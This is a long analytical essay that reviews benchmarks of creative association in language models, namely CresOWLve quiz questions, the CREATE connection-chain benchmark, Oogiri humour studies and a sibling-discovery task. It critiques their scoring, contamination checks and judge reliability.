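| Mistral Large 3 | Prompted | 17.6% | 22.2% |
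| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Prompted | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Built in | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | Built in | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 53.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 67.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 76.0% | 85.7% |

"Prompted" means the researchers asked an ordinary model to think step by step. That may be why GPT-4.1 did slightly better in English than the newer GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4's English score rose by more than 30 points, a large gain like the one GPT-5 made on Connections. But training a model to reason doesn't always help, since the two versions of Qwen3-235B scored the same in English.

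Every model's accuracy fell as the organisers' difficulty rating rose, and even the strongest models lost more than 20 points between the easiest and hardest levels. Models also tended to do worse on questions involving poems or metaphors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are older than the models Sharma and colleagues tested on puzzles, so the best current models may well score higher.

These scores depend heavily on the marking method. When only the official wording counted, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 17.8% in English instead of 53.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.3% instead of 76.0%. The stricter method rejects many correct answers, such as a full name where the key has only a surname, so using a model judge makes sense. But Ismayilzada and colleagues don't describe having people check GPT-4o's verdicts.

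Other evidence suggests that a good model judge can do this job. *Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?* (Kuznetsova, Byzov et al., 2025) compared seven candidate judges with people on 260 answers to questions from the same game. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people almost perfectly, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 and 0.93. GPT-4o was not among the seven, and the smaller GPT-4o mini reached only 0.64.

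### Why the leading models do better in Russian

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 10 points higher in Russian than in English, and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning about 15 points higher. This is surprising because most models reason better in English. Contamination could explain it, since the Russian originals have been on the web for years and the English translations are new. The originals have also appeared in material meant for training models, such as *CheGeKa*, a dataset by Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues with 29,376 training questions from the game's official database.

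Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for contamination in 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. GPT-4o rewrote each question three times by replacing words with synonyms. The researchers showed Gemini the three rewrites, labelled A to C, and asked which was the original, with "none of these" as option D. Gemini correctly chose D most often. It chose B or C only 107 times (18%), so it had no general preference for those positions.

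The researchers then put the original at B or C and ran the quiz three more times. Gemini picked it 73% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. They used a low reasoning setting so the model would rely more on memory.

This is good evidence that Gemini had seen many of the questions, though probably slightly weaker than the 73% suggests. A model could also choose the original because an experienced setter's wording may read better than a version full of substituted synonyms. The first quiz doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o had rewritten every version in it. Giving Gemini the same quiz with questions from after its training ended would show how often it can pick out an original it has never seen.

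A model can also recognise a question without remembering its answer. The researchers could have given Gemini the quiz on questions it got wrong in both languages. If it recognised those just as often, familiarity with the wording would be a poor explanation for its correct answers in Russian.

Translation may also account for some of the difference. In one question, the solver must name a property of cinema that makes viewers side with d'Artagnan over his enemy Rochefort, given that "Barbarossa" was also an example of it. In Russian, *plan* can mean both a camera shot and a military plan, such as the German plan to invade the Soviet Union. The English answer key has "close-up", which makes no sense for Barbarossa. Gemini 3 Flash identified the pun and answered "plan", but the judge marked it wrong. Questions like this should have been removed with the other 799 that depend on Russian, and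 any that remain lower the English scores for reasons unrelated to creativity.

The English scores aren't free of contamination either. A model that has memorised a Russian question and its answer may recognise the question in translation.

### Seven types of error

Three of the researchers read 150 of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers together with its written reasoning. They sorted the mistakes into seven types and revised the types as they went along. They then used the definitions to label the wrong answers of several models automatically, between 554 and 1,761 for each. These are the types, with examples from Gemini 3 Flash:

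| Error | What happens | Model's answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing creative connection | The model finds relevant knowledge but misses the link | The American Farmer (a ship) | Dorothy |
| Overthinking | It finds the right idea, then replaces it | Plan | Close-up |
| Hallucination | It invents facts or explanations | Chains and shackles | The white and black kings |
| Incorrect concept anchoring | It settles on a wrong idea early and fits the clues to it | Still waters | New Zealand |
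| Wrong hypothesis | It infers the wrong rule or shared property | Morocco | Panama |
| Wrong reference | It picks the wrong book, person or event | His own teeth | Blue carbuncle |
| Clue misinterpretation | It finds the right context but the wrong detail in it | Hollow spaces | Curvy lines |

Ismayilzada and colleagues separate missing connections from hallucinations and wrong references, which they treat as signs of failed retrieval. A model that invents a fact or thinks of the wrong book may not have the right one available, but if it has gathered the right facts and still can't answer, it has presumably failed to connect them. Missing connections and misinterpreted clues were the most common errors for most models, while hallucinations and wrong references were rare. The researchers conclude that the models' main problem is making connections, not a lack of knowledge.

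An example from CresOWLve shows how hard it is to tell these errors apart. The question is about a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, which French craftsmen had made from African materials. Two parts are missing, perhaps because someone removed them to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The gift was a chess set, and the missing parts are the two kings. Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the materials were ebony and ivory and that the missing parts were politically awkward. But it didn't connect black and white materials to chess, so it answered "chains and shackles", as symbols of slavery. CresOWLve classifies this as a hallucination, but "missing creative connection" describes it at least as well.

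Their example of a missing connection has the opposite problem. The question mentions American farmers who had to move because of money troubles or dust storms, and asks for the name of a female who moved to another country in 1911. The answer is Dorothy, the Kansas farm girl who goes to live in Oz. By the researchers' definition, the model should have found the relevant knowledge but missed the link. Instead, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about migration to Canada, a ship and the theft of the *Mona Lisa*, and never mentioned Oz.

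Gemini 3 Flash surely has plenty of information about Dorothy, but it failed to retrieve that information because it didn't connect real farmers with a fictional one. If association works by bringing remote ideas to mind, as Mednick thought, a failure of association can look the same as a failure of retrieval in a model's written reasoning, so sorting errors by what the model wrote can't fully separate the two.

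The automatic labels add more uncertainty, because the researchers checked GPT-4o's division of questions into factual and creative but don't report a similar check of the error types. The pattern of errors also varies between models. GPT-5.4 settled on a wrong idea early unusually often, which resembles the fixation that red herrings cause on Connections. A Gemini Flash model made relatively few missing-connection errors but many more wrong-reference errors than the other models.

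### Are the links what make the questions hard?

A question could also be hard because it requires many facts. To test this, Ismayilzada and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into the separate facts a solver needs. They also counted the fields each question draws on, such as music or military history, and measured the greatest semantic distance between any two of them. None of these measures correlated significantly with the organisers' difficulty ratings or with the models' accuracy.

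This makes it unlikely that long chains of retrieval are the main problem. But the number of facts is a poor measure of how hard each one is to find. A single detail from a minor novel may be harder to retrieve than five facts found in any encyclopedia. Most questions also involve two to four fields, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect.

The result for semantic distance doesn't quite fit the researchers' explanation. If remote links made the questions hard, questions that connect distant fields should be harder, and they aren't. However, the distance between "music" and "military" is a poor measure of the distance between a vapour trail and a line of sheet music. A fairer test would measure the distance between the specific ideas the solver has to connect.

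The strongest evidence comes from comparing the factual and creative groups, which CresOWLve balanced by size and difficulty rating. Every model did worse on the creative questions. In English, the gap ranged from 6.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest reasoning setting to 17.2 points for Mistral Large 3. A gap this consistent across models is unlikely to be chance, and random labeling errors would only have made it smaller.

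But the difficulty ratings describe how hard the questions are for people. A factual question with a high rating is probably hard because few teams know the fact, and a model trained on much of the web may know it anyway. A creative question with the same rating may use familiar facts and be hard because of the link between them, so extra knowledge helps less. Models would then score higher on the factual questions even if they were as good as people at making links. The comparison does suggest that models have a bigger advantage over people in knowledge than in association, but it doesn't show that they are bad at association.

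Ismayilzada and colleagues also say the two groups match in how much retrieval they require. Their evidence is that the difficulty ratings match, which isn't the same thing. They could have matched the groups more directly by using GPT-4o's lists of facts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.0% of the creative questions right in English, so a gap of 6.1 points implies about 82% on the factual ones, which GPT-4o classified as needing no creative leap. Its failure rates are therefore about 24% and 18%. The same rough calculation for Mistral Large 3 gives 82% and 65%. Creative links seem to make the questions harder for both models, but they can't account for most of the mistakes, because most of the failure rate remains on factual questions.

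In Russian, the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 2 to 3 points, depending on the setting. With 352 factual questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Contamination would also produce a small gap, because a model that has memorized the answer to a creative question doesn't need to make the link. A model that is very good at making links would show one too, so this result can't distinguish memory from skill.

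The researchers respond that contamination can't explain everything, because reasoning improved GPT-5.4's scores in both languages and open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 also showed the gap between factual and creative questions. Both points are reasonable. Memorised answers shouldn't depend so heavily on reasoning, although reasoning can also give a model more chances to recognise a familiar question.

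The researchers argue largely by elimination. They conclude that if neither the number of facts nor missing knowledge explains the difficulty, it must come from creative connections. But some questions are hard for other reasons. One of the hardest has the answer "jaws", because jaws drop in a silent scene and the film *Jaws* won awards for its sound. The question dates this to 36 years ago. Since *Jaws* came out in 1975, the question must date from around 2011 or 2012, and a model that counts back from 2026 will look for a film from about 1990.

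Other questions may have more than one good answer. The question whose expected answer is "curvy lines" concerns the sculptor Henry Moore, who associated women with nature. It asks for two words that describe features of his work and could symbolise ravines or hollows worn by wind and water. "Hollow spaces" seems to fit at least as well, especially since Moore is famous for sculptures with holes in them. The judge can accept only listed alternatives. Open-ended tests such as the CREATE benchmark avoid this problem by allowing many different connections.

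### How well human teams do

Ismayilzada and colleagues didn't test people on CresOWLve. They describe 100% as an implicit upper bound for people because expert teams in the original game solved every question at least once, and they conclude that models fall short despite having access to far more information. But most teams may have missed a question that one team solved, so a typical team could score well below 100%.

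In *Can LLM Teams Play What? Where? When?*, Kotelnikova, Byzov and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 572 questions from 2025. The best model got 37.4% right, but at least one of the six was right on 59.6%. With a hundred human teams instead of six models, almost every fair question would have at least one correct answer.

Kuznetsova and colleagues provide a better human baseline. They collected 2,600 questions from IQ Game, a website that records how often teams answer correctly. Human teams averaged 45.8%, while the best of 14 open models, a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, scored 32.4%. Kotelnikova and colleagues found a smaller gap on the 439 questions from 2025 that had human results. People averaged 49.8%, and their best team of models scored 47.6%.

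These figures allow a rough estimate of human performance on CresOWLve. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 21.1% on its Russian questions, lower than on either of the other two sets, so they are probably not unusually easy. If human teams would average near 50% on them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 85.7% in Russian and 76.0% in English would both be far above the average team's. The questions, prompts and judges differ between the studies, and Gemini may have remembered some answers. But the available evidence doesn't support the idea that the best models do worse than typical human players.

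CresOWLve shows that some models struggle with links that people find easy. When Kuznetsova and colleagues grouped questions by how many teams had solved them, the model's accuracy rose from about 13% on the hardest group to only 62% on the easiest, which at least 90% of teams had solved. One of these easy questions asks for the two-word name of the event after which a prisoner serving a life sentence demanded release. The answer is "clinical death", since someone who has died and been revived could claim to have served a life sentence. About 97% of teams got this right, while the model answered "Constitutional Court". The model could very likely define both "life sentence" and "clinical death", so this looks like a failure to connect two familiar ideas.

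Across all the questions, human success and the model's success had a correlation of only about 0.19. Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest that people and models solve the questions in different ways. That may be true, but the correlation is also low partly because it compares the success rate of many teams with a model's single right or wrong answer, which depends a lot on luck.

Models can sometimes recognise a link that they didn't find themselves. Kotelnikova and colleagues formed teams in which six models answered separately and one of them, the captain, chose the final answer. One question was about a song by Adriano Celentano with meaningless words that sound like English. Celentano said that the song reflected a divided society, and the models had to name the city he mentioned. Four models answered New York, one answered Milan and one answered Babylon. The captain dropped its own answer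 and chose Babylon, because of the biblical story in which people suddenly can't understand each other's speech.

Captains could also suggest a new answer if they judged all six to be wrong. The captain of the best team never did this in 572 questions. The team scored 44.2%, higher than any single model, but the improvement came entirely from choosing among the six answers.

### Testing the facts and the link separately

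A more direct way to find out why a model fails would be to ask it for each fact separately. GPT-4o had already written the necessary sub-questions for CresOWLve, but Ismayilzada and colleagues used them only to count facts. For the "melody" question, they could ask what vapour trails and shell bursts look like, and ask in a separate conversation what written music looks like, since any mention of written music gives away the link. If a model answered all of these correctly and still missed "melody", a lack of knowledge could hardly be the reason.

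The researchers tried a related idea in a small prototype. They took people and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemini 3 Flash write two puzzles about each, one that stated the facts plainly and one that disguised them with metaphors or analogies. The same model then tried to solve both. They kept a puzzle only if the model solved the plain version and failed on the disguised one, which left 7 puzzles from 100 subjects.

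One of the seven is about Günter Wallraff, a German undercover journalist. The model identified him from the plain version, which says he received the Gerty Spies Award and the August Bebel Prize. The disguised version describes a man who masks himself to unmask the world, with honours named after a poet who survived the camps and a man who "forged the hammer of the people". The model answered Subcomandante Marcos, the masked leader of a Mexican rebel movement.

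This design comes closer to isolating the link, because the model has shown that it can identify Wallraff from the two prizes. But the disguised version also gives less information. A prize's name identifies it exactly, while many poets survived the camps and many politicians could have forged a metaphorical hammer. The model may therefore have failed because the clues were too vague, not because the connection was too remote. Ismayilzada and colleagues plan to have people check such puzzles before using them in a finished test. Having people solve both versions would be even more useful, because a puzzle that nobody can solve once its facts are disguised is probably just unclear.

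## CREATE: finding many distinct connections

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), asks a model for as many connections as possible and has no answer key. In one example, the model must connect the actor Dakota Johnson with people who have starred in fantasy or science-fiction films. One chain goes through *Materialists*, in which Johnson appeared with Chris Evans, who played Captain America in *The Avengers*. Another goes through Antonio Banderas, who was Johnson's stepfather and voiced Puss in Boots in the *Shrek* films. The second chain adds more than another co-star would because it uses a family relationship rather than a shared film.

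The 931 questions come from Wikidata. To make one, a program picks two people or things that share a property, such as Robbie Vinton and Vincent Gallo, who were both in the cast of *Goodfellas*. It then takes another fact about one of them, such as that Gallo is a painter, and asks how Vinton is connected to a painter. This guarantees at least one chain, here through *Goodfellas* and Gallo, but any other true chain counts too, even if it isn't in Wikidata. The program removes questions where the starting person already meets the condition, and properties that too many people share, such as a native language.

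Most of the questions are about people, but 194 are about drugs and genes. In one of these, the task is to find connections between prednisolone and a substance that blocks folic acid. A possible answer is that prednisolone and methotrexate both treat ulcerative colitis, and methotrexate blocks folic acid.

### How the score works

A chain gets no credit unless every relation in it is true. There is no answer key, so OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b judges each relation using its own knowledge.

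The judge also marks each relation from 1 to 5 for how specific it is, based on roughly how many others could take the place of either person or thing in it. A relation with at most ten possible members, such as a marriage, gets 5. Relations with fewer than 100 members get 4, those with fewer than 500 get 3, and those with fewer than 5,000 get 2. "Studied at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA)" gets 1, because hundreds of thousands of people have studied there. A chain's quality is the mark of its least specific relation, so a chain that includes both a marriage and "studied at UCLA" gets 1.

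Near-duplicate chains add little to the score. The program measures the semantic distance between chains, then adjusts it so that very similar chains get almost 0 and clearly different ones get 1. For example, two chains led from George H. W. Bush to a First Lady through Ronald and Nancy Reagan. One described Bush as Reagan's vice president and the other as Reagan's successor, and the adjusted distance between them was 0.003. Two chains from the director Christopher Nolan to the writer Lisa Joy were rated further apart, at 0.77. Both went through Nolan's brother Jonathan, who is married to Joy, but one linked the brothers by family and the other by their work on the Batman films.

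The last component is patience, a setting that reduces the value of later chains. It comes from *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied models' answers are. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains it as the probability that a user will ask for another answer after each one they see. A user with a patience of 0.9 would look at ten chains on average, and one with a patience of 0.7 would look at about three.

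If *p* is the patience, *q*ᵢ is the quality of the *i*th chain, and *d*ᵢ is its distance from the most similar chain before it, then:

score = *q*₁ + *p* × *q*₂ × *d*₂ + *p*² × *q*₃ × *d*₃ + …

The program uses whichever order of the chains gives the highest total.

Suppose a model has to connect Ana, an invented actor, with winners of a small film prize, and gives three chains:

| Chain | Quality |
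|---|---|
| A: Ana's husband won the prize | 4 |
| B: Ana's father-in-law has a son who won the prize (the same man) | 4 |
| C: Ana appeared in a film whose composer won the prize | 3 |

If chains A and B are 0.1 apart and C is at distance 1 from both, the best order is A, C, B. With a patience of 0.9, the score is 4 + (0.9 × 3 × 1) + (0.81 × 4 × 0.1), or about 7.02. Chain B adds only 0.32 of this, despite its high quality.

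If the composer never won the prize, chain C adds nothing and the score falls to 4.36. But a false chain carries no further penalty, so a model loses nothing by including a connection it is unsure about.

### Which models did best

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led, followed by GPT-5. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared six models with no discount for later chains, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant. Here are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and some lower-scoring models, with a patience of 0.9:

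| Model | Score | True chains per question | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 12,100 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 19,100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 5.9 | 1,800 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 10.2 | 15.3 | 23,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 10.0 | 6.4 | 4,200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 1,100 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4,500 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4,300 |
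| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 8.7 | 5.1 | 2,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7 | 4.6 | 3,200 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1,900 |

The highest possible score is 50, for an endless list of completely different chains of top quality. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini with well under half as many true chains, because its chains were more specific and less alike. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, so current models may do better.

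More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5-mini, which wrote 12 times as much at its high setting as at its low setting and found three times as many true chains. The setting barely changed gpt-oss-120b's score, but the model also wrote only about 5% more. Two other open models, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1, wrote about the same amount when Wadhwa and colleagues doubled the limit on their reasoning. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether longer reasoning would have helped these three models.

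GPT-4.1 is a better example of a model that does well without reasoning first. It scored 9.4 while generating about a sixth as much text as GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning, which scored 8.5. But GPT-4.1 is probably a larger model with more stored knowledge.

### Asking for creativity and asking again

Wadhwa and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. They added an instruction to be creative in the types of relationships explored, or asked the model to attach a probability to each chain, a method meant to make answers more varied. In a third version, they showed the model its first answer and asked for more or different connections:

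| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| "Be creative" | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Give probabilities | 6.3 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Ask again | 13.8 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

Telling the models to be creative made little difference, perhaps because the original prompt already included a request for both obvious and little-known connections. Asking for probabilities lowered the scores because the models gave fewer chains. Asking a second time raised all three models' scores a lot, although some gain was inevitable because a second answer can only add to the score.

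Combining several independent answers from GPT-4.1 worked even better, raising its score to 16.0. This is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for a single answer, and GPT-4.1 still wrote only about a quarter as much text. So a model's score for one answer is a poor guide to how many connections it can find. A fairer ranking would let every model write the same amount of text, or keep asking each model until it ran out of new chains.

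### Caution or lack of effort?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, the model it replaced, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. These results probably have different causes.

Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much it reasons. At medium effort it didn't reason at all on these questions, so Wadhwa and colleagues used the two higher settings. Even at those settings, it wrote far less than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), which describes the model as "less prone to overthinking" and tells users to expect shorter answers to simple lookups. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that Claude may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning. A question about an actor's connections looks like a simple factual question, but a good answer needs a long search.

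Wadhwa and colleagues instead describe Claude models as conservative, meaning that they focus on checking facts and so offer fewer connections. This doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.7 very well, which seems to have just stopped earlier. The judge accepted about 56% of its chains, the same share as for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A more cautious model should have had a larger share accepted, especially since Claude Opus 4.7's chains were shorter and gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

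Caution better explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer true chains than Gemini 3 Pro even though it wrote more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less likely than its predecessor to guess wrongly when it lacked the answer. On CREATE, Gemini 3 Pro led by 4.8 points when false chains counted, but by only 1.7 when they didn't. We would expect this if many of the chains Gemini 3.1 Pro left out were false. Someone who had to check every connection might prefer its shorter list, but the score doesn't rise when a model leaves out a bad guess.

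Claude Haiku 4.5's cautious first answers left out many connections it could find. When it had to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, its reasoning kept returning to what it could verify. Asking it again raised the average number of true chains across all the questions from 2.8 to 9.4.

### How reliable is the score?

Wadhwa and colleagues checked 346 relations by hand and found that 274 were true and 72 were false. The judge rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 77% of the true ones. Although these rates average about 86%, about half of the relations the judge rejected were true.

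The errors add up because one rejected relation removes a whole chain. If the errors were independent, a true chain of three relations would have a 46% chance of surviving (0.77³), and a chain of four would have a 35% chance. The real figures may be higher, because the errors tend to involve the same obscure names. The judge once rejected a connection between two musicians because it found no record that Rick McPhail, a guitarist in the German band Tocotronic, existed. The benchmark is therefore most likely to reject little-known facts, which some remote associations depend on.

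Two people also rated how specific the relations were. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.64 with one person's, 0.58 with the other's and 0.67 with their average. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.66 between the two people, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-5-mini did better as a judge, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average.

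The score had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings of the overall creativity of a set of chains, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in those ratings. Even this may overstate how well the score matches what people ordinarily call creative, because raters were told to give top marks when almost no two chains shared a central idea, which is close to what the score already rewards. Raters were also told to prefer well-known people and things as links, while fame doesn't affect the score.

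The choice of judge matters less to the ranking. Three judges put six model versions in the same order, with GPT-5 first, although the scores changed by up to about three points. The same judges agreed much less when they rated each answer's creativity from 1 to 5, but all three put Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5 third, fourth or fifth. GPT-5 gave far more chains than Gemini 3 Pro, so its lead in CREATE may come more from quantity than from how creative each answer seems.

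### A leap or a thorough search?

GPT-5's answer to the question about Abdul-Jabbar contains 19 chains. Thirteen go through UCLA, where he studied, mostly to professors such as the mathematician Terence Tao. The other six go through the Presidential Medal of Freedom, which he received, to other recipients. This is factual recall from two long lists. Such an answer scores low because the UCLA link is not specific and many of the chains are alike. But a model with a large store of trivia could avoid both problems without making a creative leap, by finding a specific fact about each part of someone's life.

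Gemini 3 Pro's answer to the same question includes a more surprising chain. Abdul-Jabbar appeared in the comedy *Airplane!* with Leslie Nielsen, whose brother Erik served in the Canadian government under Brian Mulroney, whom the model listed as an Academy member. If that last relation is true, the chain joins two worlds that few people would connect. The formula doesn't capture this because it measures the distance between chains, not between the ideas within a chain, where Mednick's theory locates creativity.

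Wadhwa and colleagues looked for distinctive chains by comparing each model's answers with those of the other models. They took 300 questions per model and kept only true chains with a quality above 3. With the original prompt, the average distance from a chain to the nearest one from another model was only 0.02 to 0.04, so the models found largely the same connections. Asking again raised the distance to between 0.05 and 0.06, while combining independent answers from GPT-4.1 had no such effect. Models also give similar answers to everyday open questions, but in CREATE the facts limit how much answers can differ, since few people have a close family tie to any given actor.

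Even the most distinctive chains can follow a familiar pattern. One question asks how the director Jean-Pierre Jeunet is connected to a nominee for a European animation award. Only one model answered that Yolande Moreau acted in his film *Micmacs* and voiced a character in the nominated film *Mia and the Migoo*. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a novel connection, but other chains for the same question also go from a Jeunet film to a cast member to an animated film with that person's voice. A model that starts from voice acting can find such chains by searching cast lists.

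The models' written reasoning often looks like a search too. Qwen3-32B had to connect the comic actor David Koechner with someone born in Newport Beach, California. It went through his co-stars, tried less obvious areas such as charity and sport, and worked backwards from people who might have been born there. These strategies were sensible, but the model repeated itself. It could describe many possible links but didn't know the names needed to complete them, so it ended with placeholders such as "Unknown Actor X". On CresOWLve, by contrast, models often seemed to have the facts but miss the link between them.

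Wadhwa and colleagues reply that searching a huge space of possibilities is part of creative work. A model has to branch out from the starting point, drop most branches and combine existing facts in new ways, which they compare to Boden's combinational creativity. They see the same demands in generating scientific hypotheses. *MindFlow* (2026) describes an earlier form of this idea, in which researchers built networks of concepts from published papers and treated possible new links between them as hypotheses. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also describes brainstorming as a search, in which people produce ideas of varying quality and can discard the bad ones. If search is part of creative work, thoroughness is part of creativity, and a test should reward it.

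The comparison fails at the most important step, because a hypothesis proposes a relation that nobody has yet confirmed, while every relation in a CREATE chain must already be known, at least to the judge. A new and correct idea about prednisolone would probably receive no credit. *MindFlow* also points out that a research idea needs a problem, a method and an experiment as well as a link between concepts.

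A simple program could show how much of the score comes from search. It would follow every relation in Wikidata forwards from the start and backwards from the target, then keep the most specific and varied chains that connected the two. Olteteanu's solver for the Remote Associates Test worked in a similar way. If the Wikidata program outscored GPT-5.5, a high score on CREATE would be weak evidence of a leap. It would also help to measure the distance within each chain, so that the route from *Airplane!* to the Canadian government earned more credit than one through another professor at UCLA.

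## Small artificial tasks and Codenames: can training produce leaps?

In the Japanese comedy game Oogiri, players give a funny and unexpected reply to a prompt. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, quote the prompt "a taxi driver who has awakened" and the reply "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Think Outside the Box*, used the game to study what they called a leap of thought, which is a jump between seemingly unrelated ideas rather than step-by-step reasoning. They collected more than 130,000 replies in English, Chinese and Japanese and trained two open models on them.

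In the first stage of training, the model learned to write the human replies, sometimes given a noun from the reply as a clue, and to pick out and rank good ones. In the second stage, it wrote several replies of its own to each prompt, many of which had to include a random noun. Any that it ranked above the human reply became new training material.

One of the two models picked the human reply to an English prompt from four options 24.8% of the time before training and 33.6% afterwards. GPT-4 scored 20.4%, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because one of the wrong options was a reworded version of the human reply. In a survey with 154 valid responses, people tended to prefer the trained model's jokes to those of other models. Zhong and colleagues report some transfer to other tasks, with gains of about 8% at recognising shapes in clouds and 5% on a version of the Divergent Association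 Task. But that version only required choosing the most distant of nine words. The first stage of training had also used multiple-choice questions, so some of these gains may come from practice with the format.

Sakabe and colleagues later tested stronger models with no special training. Japanese speakers rated replies to 200 prompts from 0 to 4:

| Reply | Novelty | Relevance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
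| Human, most votes | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 2.32 | 2.65 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.28 | 2.83 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.23 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 2.14 | 2.26 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a serious reply | 1.37 | 3.06 | 0.98 |
| Popular reply to a different prompt | 2.38 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The average human reply is the fairer comparison, because the most popular one is the best of at least ten, while each model wrote only one. Gemini came close to the average human reply. The last two rows fit the standard definition of creativity well, since a reply must be both novel and relevant to the prompt to be funny.

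These ratings can't show whether a model invented its joke or had seen a similar one in training. Researchers can check exactly whether an output is new if they make up a small world of symbols and control everything the model learns about it.

### Choosing the punchline first

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a leap of thought more strictly in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. A task needs one if the writer must make several random choices that fit together before producing any output. The choices are also implicit, meaning the finished text doesn't spell them out. Writing "the cat chased a rat" needs no leap, because the writer can pick each word along the way and only has to keep the sentence grammatical.

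One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke has to think of it first. Someone who starts with shoes and a random profession, such as bakers, will probably not find a punchline that connects them. The listener's job is easier, much like solving a Remote Associates item with two clues, because the question already contains "shoes" and "spies."

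Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a task called sibling discovery. It has a fixed set of "parents", each with its own "children". In the joke, "sneakers" would be the parent of "shoes" and "spies". Each training example gives two children followed by their parent. The model never gets a list of the families, so it has to work them out from the examples and then produce new combinations.

The score is the number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. For example, suppose parent P has the children a, b, c and d, and parent Q has e, f, g and h. The training examples are "a, b, P", "c, d, P", "e, f, Q" and "g, h, Q". A model then writes eight outputs:

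| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| a, c, P | Counts |
| e, g, Q | Counts |
| b, d, P | Counts |
| a, c, P | Repeats an earlier output |
| a, b, P | Copies a training example |
| g, h, Q | Copies a training example |
| a, e, P | Wrong, because e belongs to Q |
| e, f, P | Wrong, because e and f belong to Q |

Three of the eight count, so the score is 37.5%. The score measures correctness, originality and variety, the three things a creative system needs on this definition, but a model can score highly without using everything it has learned. The main experiment had 5 parents with 500 children each, and the researchers sampled 1,024 outputs from the larger model. One parent has 124,750 possible pairs of children, so a model could score 100% without ever using the other four parents.

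### Why next-word training is inefficient here

The four training examples above contain all eight links between a parent and a child. A learner that chooses the parent first needs only these links, because it can pick P or Q at random and then pick two of that parent's children. With *m* parents and *n* children each, it has to learn roughly *m* × *n* links, which is 5,000 for 100 parents with 50 children each.

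A language model writes from left to right, so it produces the first child, then the second, then the parent. If it hasn't selected a parent internally before it produces the second child, it must have learned which children go with the first. There are 5,000 possible first children with about 50 possible partners each, or *m* × *n*² = 250,000 pairs, so the model needs on the order of 50 times as much data as one that selects the parent first.

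The model could avoid this by choosing a parent before it writes anything, but ordinary training does little to encourage that. During training, the model predicts each item from the correct items before it. The parent comes after both children, so the model can predict it by finding the parent they share. It learns this shortcut quickly and then gets the parent right almost every time, so errors on that item no longer train it to plan the parent in advance. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

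This explains what a network is likely to learn, but it doesn't prove that the network can't learn anything better. A network could infer that a and c are siblings from the fact that a, b, c and d all appear with P. The researchers describe the problem as a need for more data and expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

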